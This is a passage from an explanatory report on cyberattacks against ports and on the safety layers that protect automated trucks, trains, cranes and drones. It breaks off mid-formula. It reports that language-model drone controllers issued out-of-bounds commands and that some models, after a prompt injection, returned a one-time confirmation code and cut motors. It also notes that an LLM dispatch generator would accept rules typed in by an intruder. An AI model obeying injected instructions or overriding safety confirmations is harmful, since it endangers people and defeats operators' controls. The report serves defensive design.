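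A single false reservation can block traffic in a yard. If the records place a nonexistent truck at a junction, every real truck that needs to cross will wait for it to leave. In a fleet of 100 trucks that each make six moves an hour, with 30% of the moves crossing that junction, this stops 180 moves an hour.

The waiting trucks also keep their own lanes reserved, so the jam can spread. Truck 1 may hold lane A and wait for lane B, while truck 2 holds B and waits for C, and truck 3 holds C and waits for A. None of them can move, although all three work correctly. Dispatch software normally plans reservations to avoid these circular waits, but it relies on the same false records. Letting reservations expire would clear the nonexistent truck's reservation, but it could send a truck into a lane where a real one has broken down. A camera or other sensor at the junction should therefore first confirm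 that the lane is empty.

### From an office computer to the yard

Many intrusions begin on an office computer. An employee may type a password into a fake login page, or an intruder may exploit a flaw in remote-access software or use a login stolen from a supplier. Matthews reports in *Cyber Attacks Bombard US Ports With 'Thousands' of Hacks* that attackers used phishing in 43% of the maritime incidents reported to the US Coast Guard in 2025, up from 25% the year before.

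The intruder then looks for an administrator's account and a computer that connects the office network to the terminal operating system. Some connection has to exist, because shipping lines, hauliers and customs exchange data with that system all day. The terminal operating system sends orders to the dispatch system, which is part of the port's operational technology.

Ports can put several barriers on this path. A firewall can block all connections between the two networks except those on a short list. Staff who need to cross can log in again on an intermediate server, which requires a second proof of identity and records what they do. A one-way link can send crane statistics to the office while physically preventing any data from coming back, but it can't carry both job orders to the trucks and the trucks' reports to the dispatch system.

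Like duplicate sensors, barriers help much less if they share a weakness. An intruder with a 1 in 10 chance of getting past each of three independent barriers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all three, but a 1 in 10 chance if the same administrator's password opens them all. Separate accounts for office and operational systems are therefore among the most useful barriers, and they cost little.

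Matthews notes that access to a port's business network does not automatically give control of its cranes. However, an intruder may not need that control to stop the port or steal a container. A firewall that lets job orders through also lets false ones through if they come from the usual server in the usual format. The dispatch system therefore also has to check the content of each order, for example by rejecting an order for a container that the shipping line has not released.

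Staff may have little time to react to an intrusion. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI-powered tool that automates intrusions, and reported that some of its users had gained privileged access to networks in less than three hours. The FBI has not linked ARTEX to the attacks on American ports.

### Intrusions that stopped terminals

In the most expensive known case, malware reached ports through accounting software, though ports were not its target. Western governments say that Russian military intelligence altered an update of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, in June 2017. The update installed NotPetya, which destroyed data on the computers it infected and spread partly by reusing administrators' logins. The Danish shipping company Maersk used M.E.Doc in Ukraine, and NotPetya spread from there through the company's worldwide network. It disrupted 17 of Maersk's 76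 terminals, including the largest at the Port of Los Angeles. Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 office computers in ten days and estimated its losses at up to $300 million.

In July 2023 extortionists attacked Nagoya, Japan's busiest container port, and encrypted the terminal operating system that its container terminals shared. A Japanese government inquiry found that they had probably entered through remote-access equipment. The terminals could not process containers for about two and a half days, which affected 37 ships and some 20,000 containers.

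In November 2023, DP World Australia detected an intruder in its network and disconnected it from the internet. This disconnection kept lorries from collecting containers in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Fremantle for three days, and about 30,000 containers piled up. The intruder had copied employee data but, according to the company, had not installed ransomware. Outside researchers suspected that the intruder got in through a known flaw in remote-access software.

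The smugglers who infiltrated companies at the port of Antwerp between 2011 and 2013 wanted operations to continue as normal. They first emailed malicious software to staff. After the companies found it, the smugglers broke into offices and hid devices that recorded what employees typed. This gave them the positions and release codes of containers with hidden cocaine, and their drivers collected the containers before the rightful hauliers arrived. In a 2020 case, a terminal employee plugged in a USB stick that gave a hacker access.

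Antwerp has since begun to replace codes with a digital release right that each company passes to the next. A driver can no longer collect a container with a stolen code alone, but an intruder who takes over the haulage company's account can still collect one.

The latest stoppage began on Friday 4 December 2026 at Transnet, South Africa's state-owned port operator. Staff found malicious software on the terminal operating system, NAVIS, and isolated the system, which affected five of Transnet's 15 terminals. They tried to restore it that night but detected more malicious activity an hour later, according to The Maritime Executive's *South Africa’s Transnet Reports Quick Recovery After Cyberattack*. On Sunday Transnet declared force majeure, which excuses a company from its contracts because of events outside its control. It began bringing the terminals back on Monday morning and expected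 all five to be working by evening.

A sixth container terminal, Durban Gateway, kept working throughout. Daily Maverick's *South Africa's Transnet declares force majeure after cybersecurity incident* (2026) reports that it has a separate operator and its own systems. Sharing one terminal operating system among several terminals is cheaper, but one intrusion can then stop them all.

| Case | Way in | Systems reached | Stoppage |
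|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | Altered update of an accounting program | Office and terminal computers in many countries | Days at some terminals, weeks of disruption |
| Nagoya, 2023 | Probably remote-access equipment | Shared terminal operating system | About two and a half days |
| DP World Australia, 2023 | Suspected flaw in remote-access software | Company network, employee data | Three days at four ports |
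| Antwerp, 2011–2013 | Malicious emails, then hidden recording devices | Container positions and release codes | None |
| Transnet, 2026 | Not public | Terminal operating system of five terminals | About three days |

There is no public evidence that an intruder steered a crane or vehicle in any of these cases, perhaps partly because none of the attackers needed to. Destroying or encrypting data was enough to stop the terminals, and the smugglers found human drivers to collect their cocaine. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether an intruder with a different goal could steer a machine.

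Other recent intrusions did not stop cargo. An attack on the port authority of Santos in Brazil took down its office systems, and the main ones were still in final tests ten days later, on 16 November 2026. Ships kept moving, according to Martínez (2026) in *Santos Port Systems Partly Down After Hack*. It probably helped that private companies run the terminals. The authority still needed weeks to recover fully, as The Maritime Executive reports in *Cyber Incident Disrupts IT Systems at Port of Santos for Weeks*.

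Maersk's *IT security incident* (2026), published that same November, reported that an intruder had taken data from an old local system that came with an acquisition. The company expected no disruption for customers. *Port of Rotterdam investigating theft of employee data* (Greig, 2026) reported that the port authority had lost employees' names, job titles, phone numbers and email addresses, without any effect on shipping. Such a list could still help a smuggler decide whom to bribe or threaten.

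### Attempts and breaches at American ports

The Port of Los Angeles blocked more than 120 million attempted attacks in August 2026, according to gCaptain's *Top U.S. Container Port Foiled Around 120 Million Cyberattacks Last Month* (2026). That is nearly double its monthly average in 2023, according to Al Amir's *US ports under cyber siege as hacking attempts surge*. Attackers tried to obtain passwords, install malware and enter networks.

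The Los Angeles figure works out at about 3.9 million attempts a day. In November the head of the Port of Corpus Christi in Texas, the largest US export port for crude oil, spoke of "hundreds if not thousands" a day. Los Angeles is unlikely to face thousands of times as many attackers, so the ports probably count differently. One automated program can try thousands of passwords or network addresses in a minute, and a port can count these as one attempt or as thousands. A count of blocked attempts also leaves out any that succeeded unnoticed.

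Confirmed incidents are much rarer. According to Matthews, the Coast Guard dealt with 42 reports of maritime incidents in 2025, six more than in 2024. Random variation alone would make two yearly counts of this size differ by six or more about half the time, so the 17% rise described in news reports may not reflect a real increase. The count also depends on what companies report and how the Coast Guard records it. GAO's *Additional Efforts Needed to Address Cybersecurity Risks to the Maritime Transportation System* (2025) found the Coast Guard's records from July 2019 to May 2024 too unreliable to establish the number of incidents.

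On 4 August 2026, an intruder breached the computer systems of North Carolina's port authority, which runs two seaports and an inland terminal. The authority had contained the breach by the next morning, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cyberattack Slows Operations at North Carolina’s Three Ports*, but it warned of delays at the gates of all three sites because of a system-wide outage. Employees had to process cargo by hand. There were no reports of an intruder controlling equipment.

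In the same month, federal investigators boarded two tankers bound for Galveston, Texas, after intruders reportedly entered the ships' networks near the Strait of Gibraltar. The authorities reported no damage and no danger to the crews.

### PortAgent, a dispatcher written by a language model

A dispatch program written for one terminal rarely works at another, because the lanes, vehicles and local rules differ. Specialists can take weeks or months to adapt one. Hu and colleagues designed PortAgent to do this with a language model.

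PortAgent receives a map of the lanes, a list of vehicles and jobs, and the local rules in ordinary language. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then performs four roles in turn. It finds a similar example in a library, describes the new problem mathematically, writes a program to solve it, and runs the program to look for errors. If it finds any, it revises the description and the code, up to three times in all. The finished program calculates the routes, so the language model does not control vehicles directly.

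The program looks for the routes with the smallest total distance:

Z = Σ dᵢⱼ × xᵥᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the length of the lane from point i to point j, and xᵥᵢⱼ is 1 if vehicle v uses that lane and 0 otherwise. The sum covers all vehicles and lanes. Further equations make each vehicle start and finish in the right places and leave every point it enters along the way. If the lane between points 6 and 7 is closed, the program sets x to 0 for that lane in both directions.

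Hu and colleagues tested PortAgent on a simulated network with 20 points and 30 automated guided vehicles. The tests covered three kinds of rule: a closed road, a road forbidden to certain trucks, and a compulsory route for dangerous goods. Each rule was tested with five sets of starting points and destinations and in three wordings, from a technician's everyday language to a scientist's formulas, for a total of 45 tests. For comparison, a human expert wrote a correct program for each test.

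PortAgent needed 83 seconds on average, and all 45 of its programs ran. Of these, 42 found the same total distance as the expert's, and the other three were based on a wrong interpretation of the rule. For example, one kept a vehicle on the compulsory route for its whole journey, although the rule covered only part of it. PortAgent did not detect these mistakes because its checks test for faulty code, not misinterpreted rules.

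The technician's wording led to 13 correct results out of 15, the engineer's to 14 and the scientist's to 15. Hu and colleagues conclude that a user's expertise makes no significant difference, so the port no longer needs specialists. But 15 tests per wording are too few to rule out a real difference, and the scientist's precise wording did best.

The scoring may also have hidden some mistakes. It compares only total distances, so a program that ignored a closed road would count as correct if no vehicle's shortest route used that road. The experiment left out much of a dispatcher's work. Each job already had a vehicle assigned to it, and the equations do not prevent two vehicles from using the same lane at once.

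The study evaluated PortAgent's adaptability, speed, and need for expertise and data, but not its security, so the 93% success rate applies only to honest input. PortAgent would treat the sentence "the road between points 6 and 7 is closed" the same way whether a supervisor or an intruder had typed it. A correct program would then send the fleet on a detour or, if that road was the only way to a berth, find no route there.

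PortAgent also adds solved problems to its library as examples for later ones. A working port would have no expert solutions to compare them with, so a harmful program that ran without errors could become an example for later programs.

A port could reduce both risks and keep the convenience of ordinary language. It could accept rules only from named staff who sign them, as with the signed missions for trucks. Checking 30 finished routes is far easier than calculating them, so a separate, conventional program could then check every proposed route against the map and the signed rules.

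### A truck that reports a false position or load

An attacker who cannot get into the dispatch system may still take over one truck. Authentication does not help in this case, because the truck signs its false reports with its own valid key.

A compromised truck can report that it has left a junction while it is still standing there. The dispatch system then reserves the junction for another truck, which has to detect the first truck with its own sensors and brake. If the compromised truck instead claims to be at a junction that is empty, other trucks wait unnecessarily. It can also report the wrong bay for a container it has delivered.

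The dispatch system can reject some of these reports by checking whether the truck could have travelled the reported distance. A truck with a top speed of 25 kilometres an hour covers at most 69 metres in ten seconds, so a report that it moved 200 metres in that time is false. A careful attacker would make the false position move at a normal speed, so the port also needs observations from other machines.

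A neighbouring truck can measure the position of truck 17 with its lidar. The dispatch system should tolerate small differences between this measurement and truck 17's report, because both contain errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add up:

limit = 2.58 × √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²)

For example, the two trucks' positions and the lidar's distance measurement might each have a typical error of 10 centimetres. If the neighbour's heading is off by 0.3 degrees, that adds about 16 centimetres at a distance of 30 metres. A limit of about 0.6 metres would then accept 99% of honest reports. The check would expose a truck that falsely reports being in another bay, but not one that shifts its reported position by half a metre.

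Fixed equipment provides further checks. A crane's load sensor can reveal a false weight, and its camera can read the container number. Before closing the job, the dispatch system can also require the crane at bay 12 to confirm that it has received the container, so the attacker would have to compromise the crane as well.

A radio antenna can send the truck an unpredictable message and time the reply. The truck can appear further away by replying late, but not closer than it is, because its reply cannot travel faster than light.

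These comparisons also reveal uncompromised trucks that are receiving false satellite positions. The dispatch system should stop these trucks too, but they need a different repair. Attestation can help distinguish them from compromised trucks, since a truck that passes is more likely to be receiving false positions than to have been taken over.

### Blocklists and false accusations

A dispatch system that has identified a compromised truck can put it on a blocklist. The system then stops giving the truck jobs, rejects its key and instructs the other trucks to ignore its reports. The truck may still be moving or standing in a lane, so the system also has to close the area around it until staff remove it.

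Attackers can use a blocklist against the fleet. When two trucks contradict each other, either may be at fault. If a single accusation could block a truck, one compromised truck in a fleet of 100 could accuse the other 99 and stop the port.

A safer rule requires accusations from at least F + 1 trucks, where F is the largest number of compromised trucks the port wants to tolerate. At least one accuser is then honest, so compromised trucks can't block an honest one by themselves. But a compromised truck can avoid being blocked if fewer than F + 1 honest trucks are close enough to observe it. At the edge of a yard, fixed cameras may have to provide the missing observations. An honest accuser can also be wrong, for example because of a reflection in its lidar data.

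### Agreeing on a value when one member lies

Some groups of machines have no central computer to check their reports. For example, drones out of contact with their base may have to agree on a common speed. They can do this by repeatedly exchanging values, with each drone adopting the average of its own value and all those it receives.

If the vehicles in a fleet agree on a speed by repeatedly averaging all their values, one compromised member can control the result by never changing its own value. Suppose four uncompromised vehicles start with values of 18, 20, 22 and 24 kilometres an hour, and a fifth always reports 60. After the first round the four are at 28.8, and after ten rounds they are at about 56.

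In resilient consensus, each member discards the F highest and F lowest reports and averages the rest. With F = 1, the vehicles discard 60 and 18 and average 20, 22 and 24, so all four honest vehicles agree on 22 after one round.

The compromised vehicle can also send different values to different vehicles. For example, it could always report 60 to two of them and 0 to the other two.

| Round | Vehicles that receive 60 | Vehicles that receive 0 | Difference |
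|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 21.3 | 20.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 21.1 | 20.9 | 0.2 |

The difference shrinks to a third in each round, so the honest vehicles still converge on a common speed. By sending everyone the same false value, the compromised vehicle can move that speed anywhere between 20 and 22, but never outside the range that the honest vehicles started with.

In this example, every vehicle hears from every other. In larger groups, some vehicles are out of range of each other, and discarding reports can then prevent agreement even if every report is true. This can happen with two groups of four drones, where each drone hears from the other three in its group and one partner in the other group. If one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, each drone receives only one value from outside its group, discards it as the highest or lowest, and never changes its own value.

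LeBlanc, Zhang, Koutsoukos and Sundaram studied a version of the method in which each member always keeps its own value. They proved in 2013 that this version tolerates F compromised members if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its members, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. A 3-robust network can therefore tolerate one compromised member. The two groups of drones form a network that is only 1-robust, even though an attacker would have to remove four drones to cut it in two.

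If every member receives messages from all the others, r is n/2, rounded up, where n is the number of members. Such a fleet therefore needs at least five vehicles to satisfy the condition for one compromised member, and at least nine for two. A fleet of 100 satisfies it for up to 24.

The guarantee no longer holds if more than F members are compromised. If F is 1 and two of the five vehicles report 60 while the honest ones prefer 18, 20 and 22, each honest vehicle discards one 60 and the 18, and the remaining values average 34. Attackers who exploit a flaw in shared software may take over all five vehicles at once.

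Resilient consensus also works only for a value that all members should share, such as a speed or the time. Trucks are supposed to have different positions, so discarding the highest and lowest values would remove honest reports and could leave false ones.

Discarding extreme values matters less in most ports because one central dispatcher makes the decisions, so the trucks do not have to reach a consensus. The dispatch system can instead check the trucks' reports against job orders and data from cranes and cameras, which is more informative. But an intruder in the dispatch system can misdirect the whole fleet, even if no truck is compromised.

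A port could run its dispatch system on several servers that must agree before sending an order. It would normally need four servers to tolerate one compromised server that sends the others conflicting messages. This would help only if an intruder could not enter all four with the same password or through the same flaw, and if the servers did not all copy their data from one falsified record.

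## Safety controllers that can overrule the autonomous system

An intruder in the dispatch system can misdirect a whole fleet, but each truck also has a safety controller that can stop the truck. The controller checks whether the truck can still stop in time and brakes before that becomes impossible. It does this whether the danger comes from a false sensor reading, a forged command or a software fault, so it does not have to recognise an attack. It does not protect cargo when a truck drives safely to the wrong bay.

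### The Simplex design

Many safety controllers follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, such as a planner with neural networks, normally drives the machine. A safe controller can do only a few things, such as braking, but is simple enough to verify. A safety monitor checks the machine's state and switches control of the motors and brakes between the two.

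The safe controller sometimes steers the machine away from danger instead of stopping it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground by rolling the aircraft and pulling it up.

The monitor has to switch control to the safety controller before the machine breaks a safety rule. Suppose a truck travels at 6 metres per second (about 22 kilometres an hour) towards a part of the yard that is closed for maintenance. Its brakes respond half a second after the command and then slow it by 2 metres per second every second, which is much gentler braking than the lidar tests assumed.

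distance before the brakes respond: 6 × 0.5 = 3 metres

braking distance: 6² / (2 × 2) = 9 metres

total: 12 metres

At 11 metres from the closed area, the truck has not broken any rule, but it can no longer stop in time and will enter the area at 2 metres a second. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no rule, from recoverable states, in which the safe controller can still prevent a violation. The monitor has to keep the truck in a recoverable state.

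The monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it checks every tenth of a second, the truck travels 0.6 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch at 12.6 metres, or slightly earlier if the truck may be accelerating.

Worn brakes also increase the stopping distance. If they slowed the truck by only 1.5 metres per second every second, it would need 15 metres to stop. For yard cranes, *Recommended Minimum Safety Features for Container Yard Equipment* (2012) calls for a test of the stopping distance every year. PEMA (which represents equipment makers), TT Club (an insurer) and ICHCA International (a cargo-handling association) published it as voluntary guidance.

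### Safety filters

A Simplex monitor replaces the planner's command completely. A safety filter changes it only as much as necessary. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive in every safe state x, and the filter then applies two rules:

permitted commands: those for which dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x)

chosen command: the permitted command u that minimises ‖u − u_planner‖²

The first rule limits how fast h may fall. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. A smaller value of the constant α makes the filter intervene earlier. The second rule selects the permitted command closest to the planner's, so it leaves a safe command unchanged.

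For the truck, h can be the distance left over after full braking:

h = d − v² / (2 × 2)

Here v is the speed and d is the distance to the closed area when the brakes respond, half a second from now. The plain distance would not work as h, because it stays positive until the truck reaches the closed area, when it is too late to brake.

If the truck accelerates at a, then h changes at a rate of −v × (1 + a/2). The first rule therefore becomes:

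a ≤ 2 × (α × h / v − 1)

The table shows the result at 6 metres per second with α = 1 per second, when the planner commands an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared.

| Distance to the closed area now | h | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Filter's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 12 m | 2 | Accelerate at 0.5, as planned |
| 18 m | 6 m | 0 | Keep the same speed |
| 15 m | 3 m | −1 | Brake at half strength |
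| 12 m | 0 m | −2 | Brake fully |

Full braking satisfies the rule whenever h is not negative, so the filter can always find a permitted command. This holds only because h includes the braking distance the truck can actually achieve.

### How a position error uses up the margin

The filter calculates h from the estimated position. Suppose the designers add a 3-metre margin, so the truck begins full braking 15 metres from the closed area instead of 12. If a false signal puts the estimated position 3 metres behind the true one, the truck is only 12 metres away when it begins braking, and it stops at the edge of the closed area.

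*SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports larger position errors, of more than 4.2 metres, on real ground vehicles after researchers spoofed the lidar used for positioning. An error of 4.2 metres along the lane would take the example truck 1.2 metres into the closed area, and the truck would cross the boundary at about 2 metres a second. An attacker can also target the safety filter directly. In *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024), false sensor data made a filter pass unsafe commands to a balancing pendulum.

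One remedy is to include the largest possible position error, e, in the function:

h = d − e − v² / (2 × 2)

With an error of up to 3 metres, the truck has to begin full braking at 15 metres or, if it has only 12 metres, travel no faster than about 5.1 metres a second. The error allowed for, e, has to be the largest an attacker can cause without detection, which may be far more than the typical error. In the earlier positioning example, a margin could cover the 1.6 metres of drift possible when the filter added up residuals, but not the 50 metres possible when it tested each reading alone.

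*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes software designed to keep a drone safe when any one of its sensor readings may be false. The software leaves out each reading in turn, calculates which positions are consistent with the rest, and looks for a command that is safe for all of these positions. If there is none, it tells the drone to stop moving.

The researchers tested this on a real drone that had to stay within a square six metres wide. They attacked one position measurement by fixing it at a constant value, adding noise, scaling it down or shifting it by 1.5 metres. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square under every attack except added noise. With the secure filter, it returned to safety and continued its route, although it stayed further from one side under the shift attack.

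The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the two sets of measurements were copies of the same data and the researchers changed one copy in software. The method also tolerates only one false measurement, so a false signal that misleads two satellite receivers could defeat it. Feng and colleagues recommend evaluating such safeguards while the machine senses, decides and moves, because the effects of an error can grow as it repeats these steps.

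### Scanners that measure the danger directly

Safety scanners use laser pulses to measure a truck's distance from a person in front of it, without needing the truck's position. They can stop a machine without going through the planner. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland certified the first one for outdoor use in 2019, according to ProcessOnline's *First certification of a safety laser scanner for outdoor use* (2019).

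That model's protective field extends only 4 metres, and its response time is at least 90 milliseconds, according to the manufacturer's page, SICK's *outdoorScan3*. With the example truck's brakes and total delay, the truck can stop within 4 metres only at speeds up to about 11 kilometres an hour. The scanner also has a 40-metre warning field, which can slow the truck earlier, but warning fields are generally not safety-rated. A newer product from MicroVision has a safety zone of up to 15 metres, according to the company's *MOVIA Safety*. That would allow speeds up to about 24 kilometres an hour.

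SICK's scanner has the safety ratings PL d and SIL 2, which correspond to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. These ratings cover faults but not attacks, so adding a sensor that works on a different physical principle would help more than adding a second scanner. The radar in Drives & Controls' *3D safety system protects workers in tough environments* (2026) has the same ratings and a protective field of 5 metres, but it is for stationary equipment, for example to monitor the area where a crane loads lorries.

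Yard cranes already use scanners in that area. The system described in WorldCargo News' *Automation system receives EN ISO 13849 certification* (2024) recognises a lorry as a permitted object but can stop the crane if the driver leaves the cab. Two separate computers evaluate the scans and compare results. This catches a fault in one computer, but both would receive the same false data if an attacker deceived the scanners.

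Sensors on a truck also need software that engineers can verify. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a lidar detector without a neural network. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

y ≥ k × x + b

The constants k and b depend on the lidar and the software. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be to be detected, so the smallest obstacle that the vehicle must avoid determines its maximum safe speed. In simulation, a driving system that missed an obstacle in its lane hit it in all ten runs, but there were no collisions with the safety layer.

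The guarantee assumes that the lidar works correctly and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover lidar spoofing or a lorry driving towards the truck. Bansal and colleagues also proved that the guarantee fails if the safety detector uses data from a learned component that the main detector also depends on, because one error could then disable both.

### Separate computers, power and wiring

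*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the safe controller and the monitor run in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the planner, one crash can stop all three. *S3A* (2012) describes a design that runs the safe controller and the monitor on a separate chip.

Nesti and colleagues ran the whole system on one chip, divided into two isolated parts. One part ran the neural network and had internet access. The other, which had no internet access, read the lidar and controlled the motors. As a wheeled rover approached an obstacle, the safety monitor limited its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre a second, and stopped it when it got too close. A person then had to confirm that it could continue.

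The researchers simulated an attack that doubled the neural network's speed commands, to as much as 2 metres a second. The monitor reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of a 20-metre corridor without an emergency stop. In another test, they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. These tests show that the monitor can contain a hijacked planner, but they did not test whether the isolation would withstand an intruder. The researchers changed the speed through a setting they had built in and did not try to break into the protected part.

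Tampering with hardware can defeat protection that exists only in software. In *Glitch in the Sky* (2026), researchers disturbed the power supply of a drone's flight controller. In two of three simulated emergencies, the disturbance made the drone hover instead of returning home. The attack also bypassed safety functions in tests on a real circuit board. It requires an implant inside the drone, so the risk comes mainly from suppliers and maintenance staff.

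A backup inside the same device offers limited protection. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a board that switches a drone to a second version of its software if the first fails or an attacker takes it over. Both versions could still fail if they shared a power supply and it was damaged. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes using circuits close to the motors to limit thrust and movement, but they have not built a prototype.

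On a truck, the safety controller should have its own power supply and its own wires to the drive and brakes. If it sent its stop command over the CAN bus, an attacker with access to the bus could block the command or send a conflicting one. The brakes should also work without power. PEMA, TT Club and ICHCA International recommend that yard cranes have spring-applied brakes, which need power only to release.

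PEMA, TT Club and ICHCA International also recommend connecting the gates of dangerous areas to the crane so that it cannot operate while a gate is open. Ideally, the gate also stays locked until all dangerous movement has stopped. Large automated areas often rely on software instead. APM Terminals' *Safe operation* describes a fenced terminal where the system closes part of the area to driverless vehicles before maintenance staff enter. If such a closure exists only in the dispatch software, someone who breaks into that software could cancel it, and a vehicle with a false position reading could drive into the closed area. A switch at the gate that directly cuts the drive power of nearby vehicles would avoid both problems.

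### Geofences and flight termination for drones

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) tested a geofence, a boundary that a drone may not cross, on drones controlled by language models. A server on the ground checked every command before passing it to the drone, and the models could not change the boundary. In 110 simulated trials, the researchers told a model to fly a drone 50 kilometres away, outside the fence. The models declined in 48 trials and issued the command in 62, and the server blocked it every time. The server also blocked five such commands during flights of real drones in netted cages.

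Before cutting a simulated drone's motors, the server sent the model a one-time code and required the model to send it back. This safeguard failed when some models, after a prompt injection, returned the code and cut the motors. The geofence worked better because its decision did not depend on the model.

Ramos Silva and Burke also found faults in their own safety software, including an altitude check that could have hidden a breach of the fence. They corrected these, but a port would still have to ensure that the server receives the drone's true position and that no command reaches the drone unchecked. A false satellite position could therefore take the drone outside the fence while the server still places it inside. Tests on real aircraft are still uncommon. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) notes that several earlier studies did not establish whether their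 monitoring methods work on physical drones in real time.

A flight-termination device is the last resort if a drone leaves its permitted area. It cuts the motors and may release a parachute. In the cage flights, a safety pilot held a radio switch that could stop the motors without the server or the model, but the switch acted through the drone's autopilot. A more independent device has its own battery and radio receiver and cuts the motor power directly. It also needs to authenticate the termination command.

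A falling drone, like a truck, needs a safety margin. If its motors stop 30 metres above the ground while it is flying at 10 metres a second, it falls for about 2.5 seconds and lands about 25 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. A parachute that slows the fall to 5 metres a second makes the impact much gentler, but the drone takes six seconds to land and drifts 48 metres in a wind of 8 metres a second. The geofence therefore has to be at least 48 metres from the nearest people.

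### Interlocking and automatic train protection

Railways have long used separate layers of this kind. An interlocking keeps a signal at red unless the points ahead are locked in the correct position, the track is clear and no other train has a conflicting route. If an intruder in the traffic-control system requests a route onto an occupied track, the interlocking rejects the request. The intruder can still hold trains or send them along a safe but wrong route.

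In automatic train protection, an onboard computer receives the distance the train may travel and the speed limits along the way, calculates where the train must begin braking, and applies the brakes if the driver or the automatic driving system does not. The European Train Control System (ETCS) and positive train control in the United States work this way.

ETCS allows for error in the train's estimated position. The permitted error is 5 metres plus 5% of the distance travelled since the last reference beacon, so one kilometre after a beacon the train may be up to 55 metres from its estimated position. The computer plans braking as if the train were at the front of that range. A freight train travelling at 20 metres per second and decelerating at 0.3 metres per second squared needs about 667 metres to brake, so 55 metres adds only 8%. An error of even 5 metres would add over 40% to the example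 truck's braking distance of 12 metres.

The train protection system ETCS authenticates radio messages with secret keys, but its track beacons use only error-detecting codes, which do not prevent deliberate forgery. ETCS enforces speed limits and the end of the permitted route, but it does not detect obstacles. A driverless ore train could have valid permission to proceed while a car stood on one of the railway's public level crossings, so crossings need their own detectors connected to the signalling.

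### Triton, an attack on the safety layer

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system of an oil refinery outside the United States. A refinery's safety system shuts down a process before it becomes dangerous, and is separate from the computers that normally run the process. The attackers' malware, Triton, was the first to target this type of equipment, according to *Triton (2017)*, a page from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE).

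The attack caused two emergency shutdowns. A US Justice Department official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) said it was meant to cause physical damage by disabling the function that normally prevents a catastrophic failure. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues investigated the case for a security company and concluded in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the attackers had caused a shutdown by accident. The investigators later found the same attackers at a second facility.

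Fortune (2022) reported that American prosecutors had charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute linked to the Russian defence ministry. The charges are allegations, but the shutdowns show that attackers can reach a safety system in a working plant. The refinery's safety system stopped the process in response to the interference. If the attackers had disabled the system without triggering a shutdown, the refinery would have kept running normally, and the staff might not have learned that it was unprotected until an emergency.

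The same could happen to a truck, since disabling its safety controller doesn't affect normal driving. Operators can make such an attack harder by keeping the controller off all networks and requiring a physical key and a cable to change its program. They also need to test it often. If inspectors test it once a year, a disabled controller goes unnoticed for six months on average. If each truck has to stop for a dummy obstacle at the start of every shift, operators would discover a disabled controller within one shift, although malicious software could still behave correctly during the test.

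## Stopping, human takeover and recovery

When a safety controller overrules the planner, a truck usually ends up stopped in a lane with a container on it. Someone then has to find out why it stopped and whether it can safely continue. An attacker who caused the stop only to delay freight has already succeeded, and the damage depends on how long the port takes to restart.

### Why a stop is safe for some machines and not for others

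A safety controller can bring a truck or train to its safe state just by braking. Once stopped, neither can run anyone over, and neither needs a position estimate, radio link or planner to stay where it is. Signalling also keeps other trains out of the section that a stopped train occupies.

Once a train has stopped, its brakes have to keep holding. In November 2018 an ore train run by the mining company BHP stopped in the Pilbara after a brake-control cable came apart. The driver climbed down to apply the hand brakes, but the main brakes released after about an hour. The train ran 92 kilometres with nobody on board before the company deliberately derailed it.

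A stopped train can also block a level crossing. If the 42 public crossings on Rio Tinto's 1,900-kilometre ore railway are evenly spaced, a 2.4-kilometre train that stops at a random place has about a 5% chance of blocking one.

A drone in flight has no equally simple safe state. Hovering uses power, and the drone has to measure its own movement to stay in one place, so a false satellite signal can move it, as in the Texas test. The battery also limits how long it can wait:

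longest wait = battery time left − time to fly back − reserve for landing

Suppose a drone is two kilometres from its base with 12 minutes of battery left. It flies at 10 metres a second, but against a wind of 5 metres a second it needs almost seven minutes to return. With a two-minute reserve, it can wait about three minutes for a lost radio link to return. If an attacker jams the link for longer, the drone has to either fly back, which requires a reliable position, or land where it is, which may be in water or a truck lane. A port therefore has to choose emergency landing places along each inspection route in advance.

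A crane that stops with a container in the air leaves it swinging. If the crane's trolley stops abruptly, the load swings out by roughly:

swing = speed × √(rope length / gravity)

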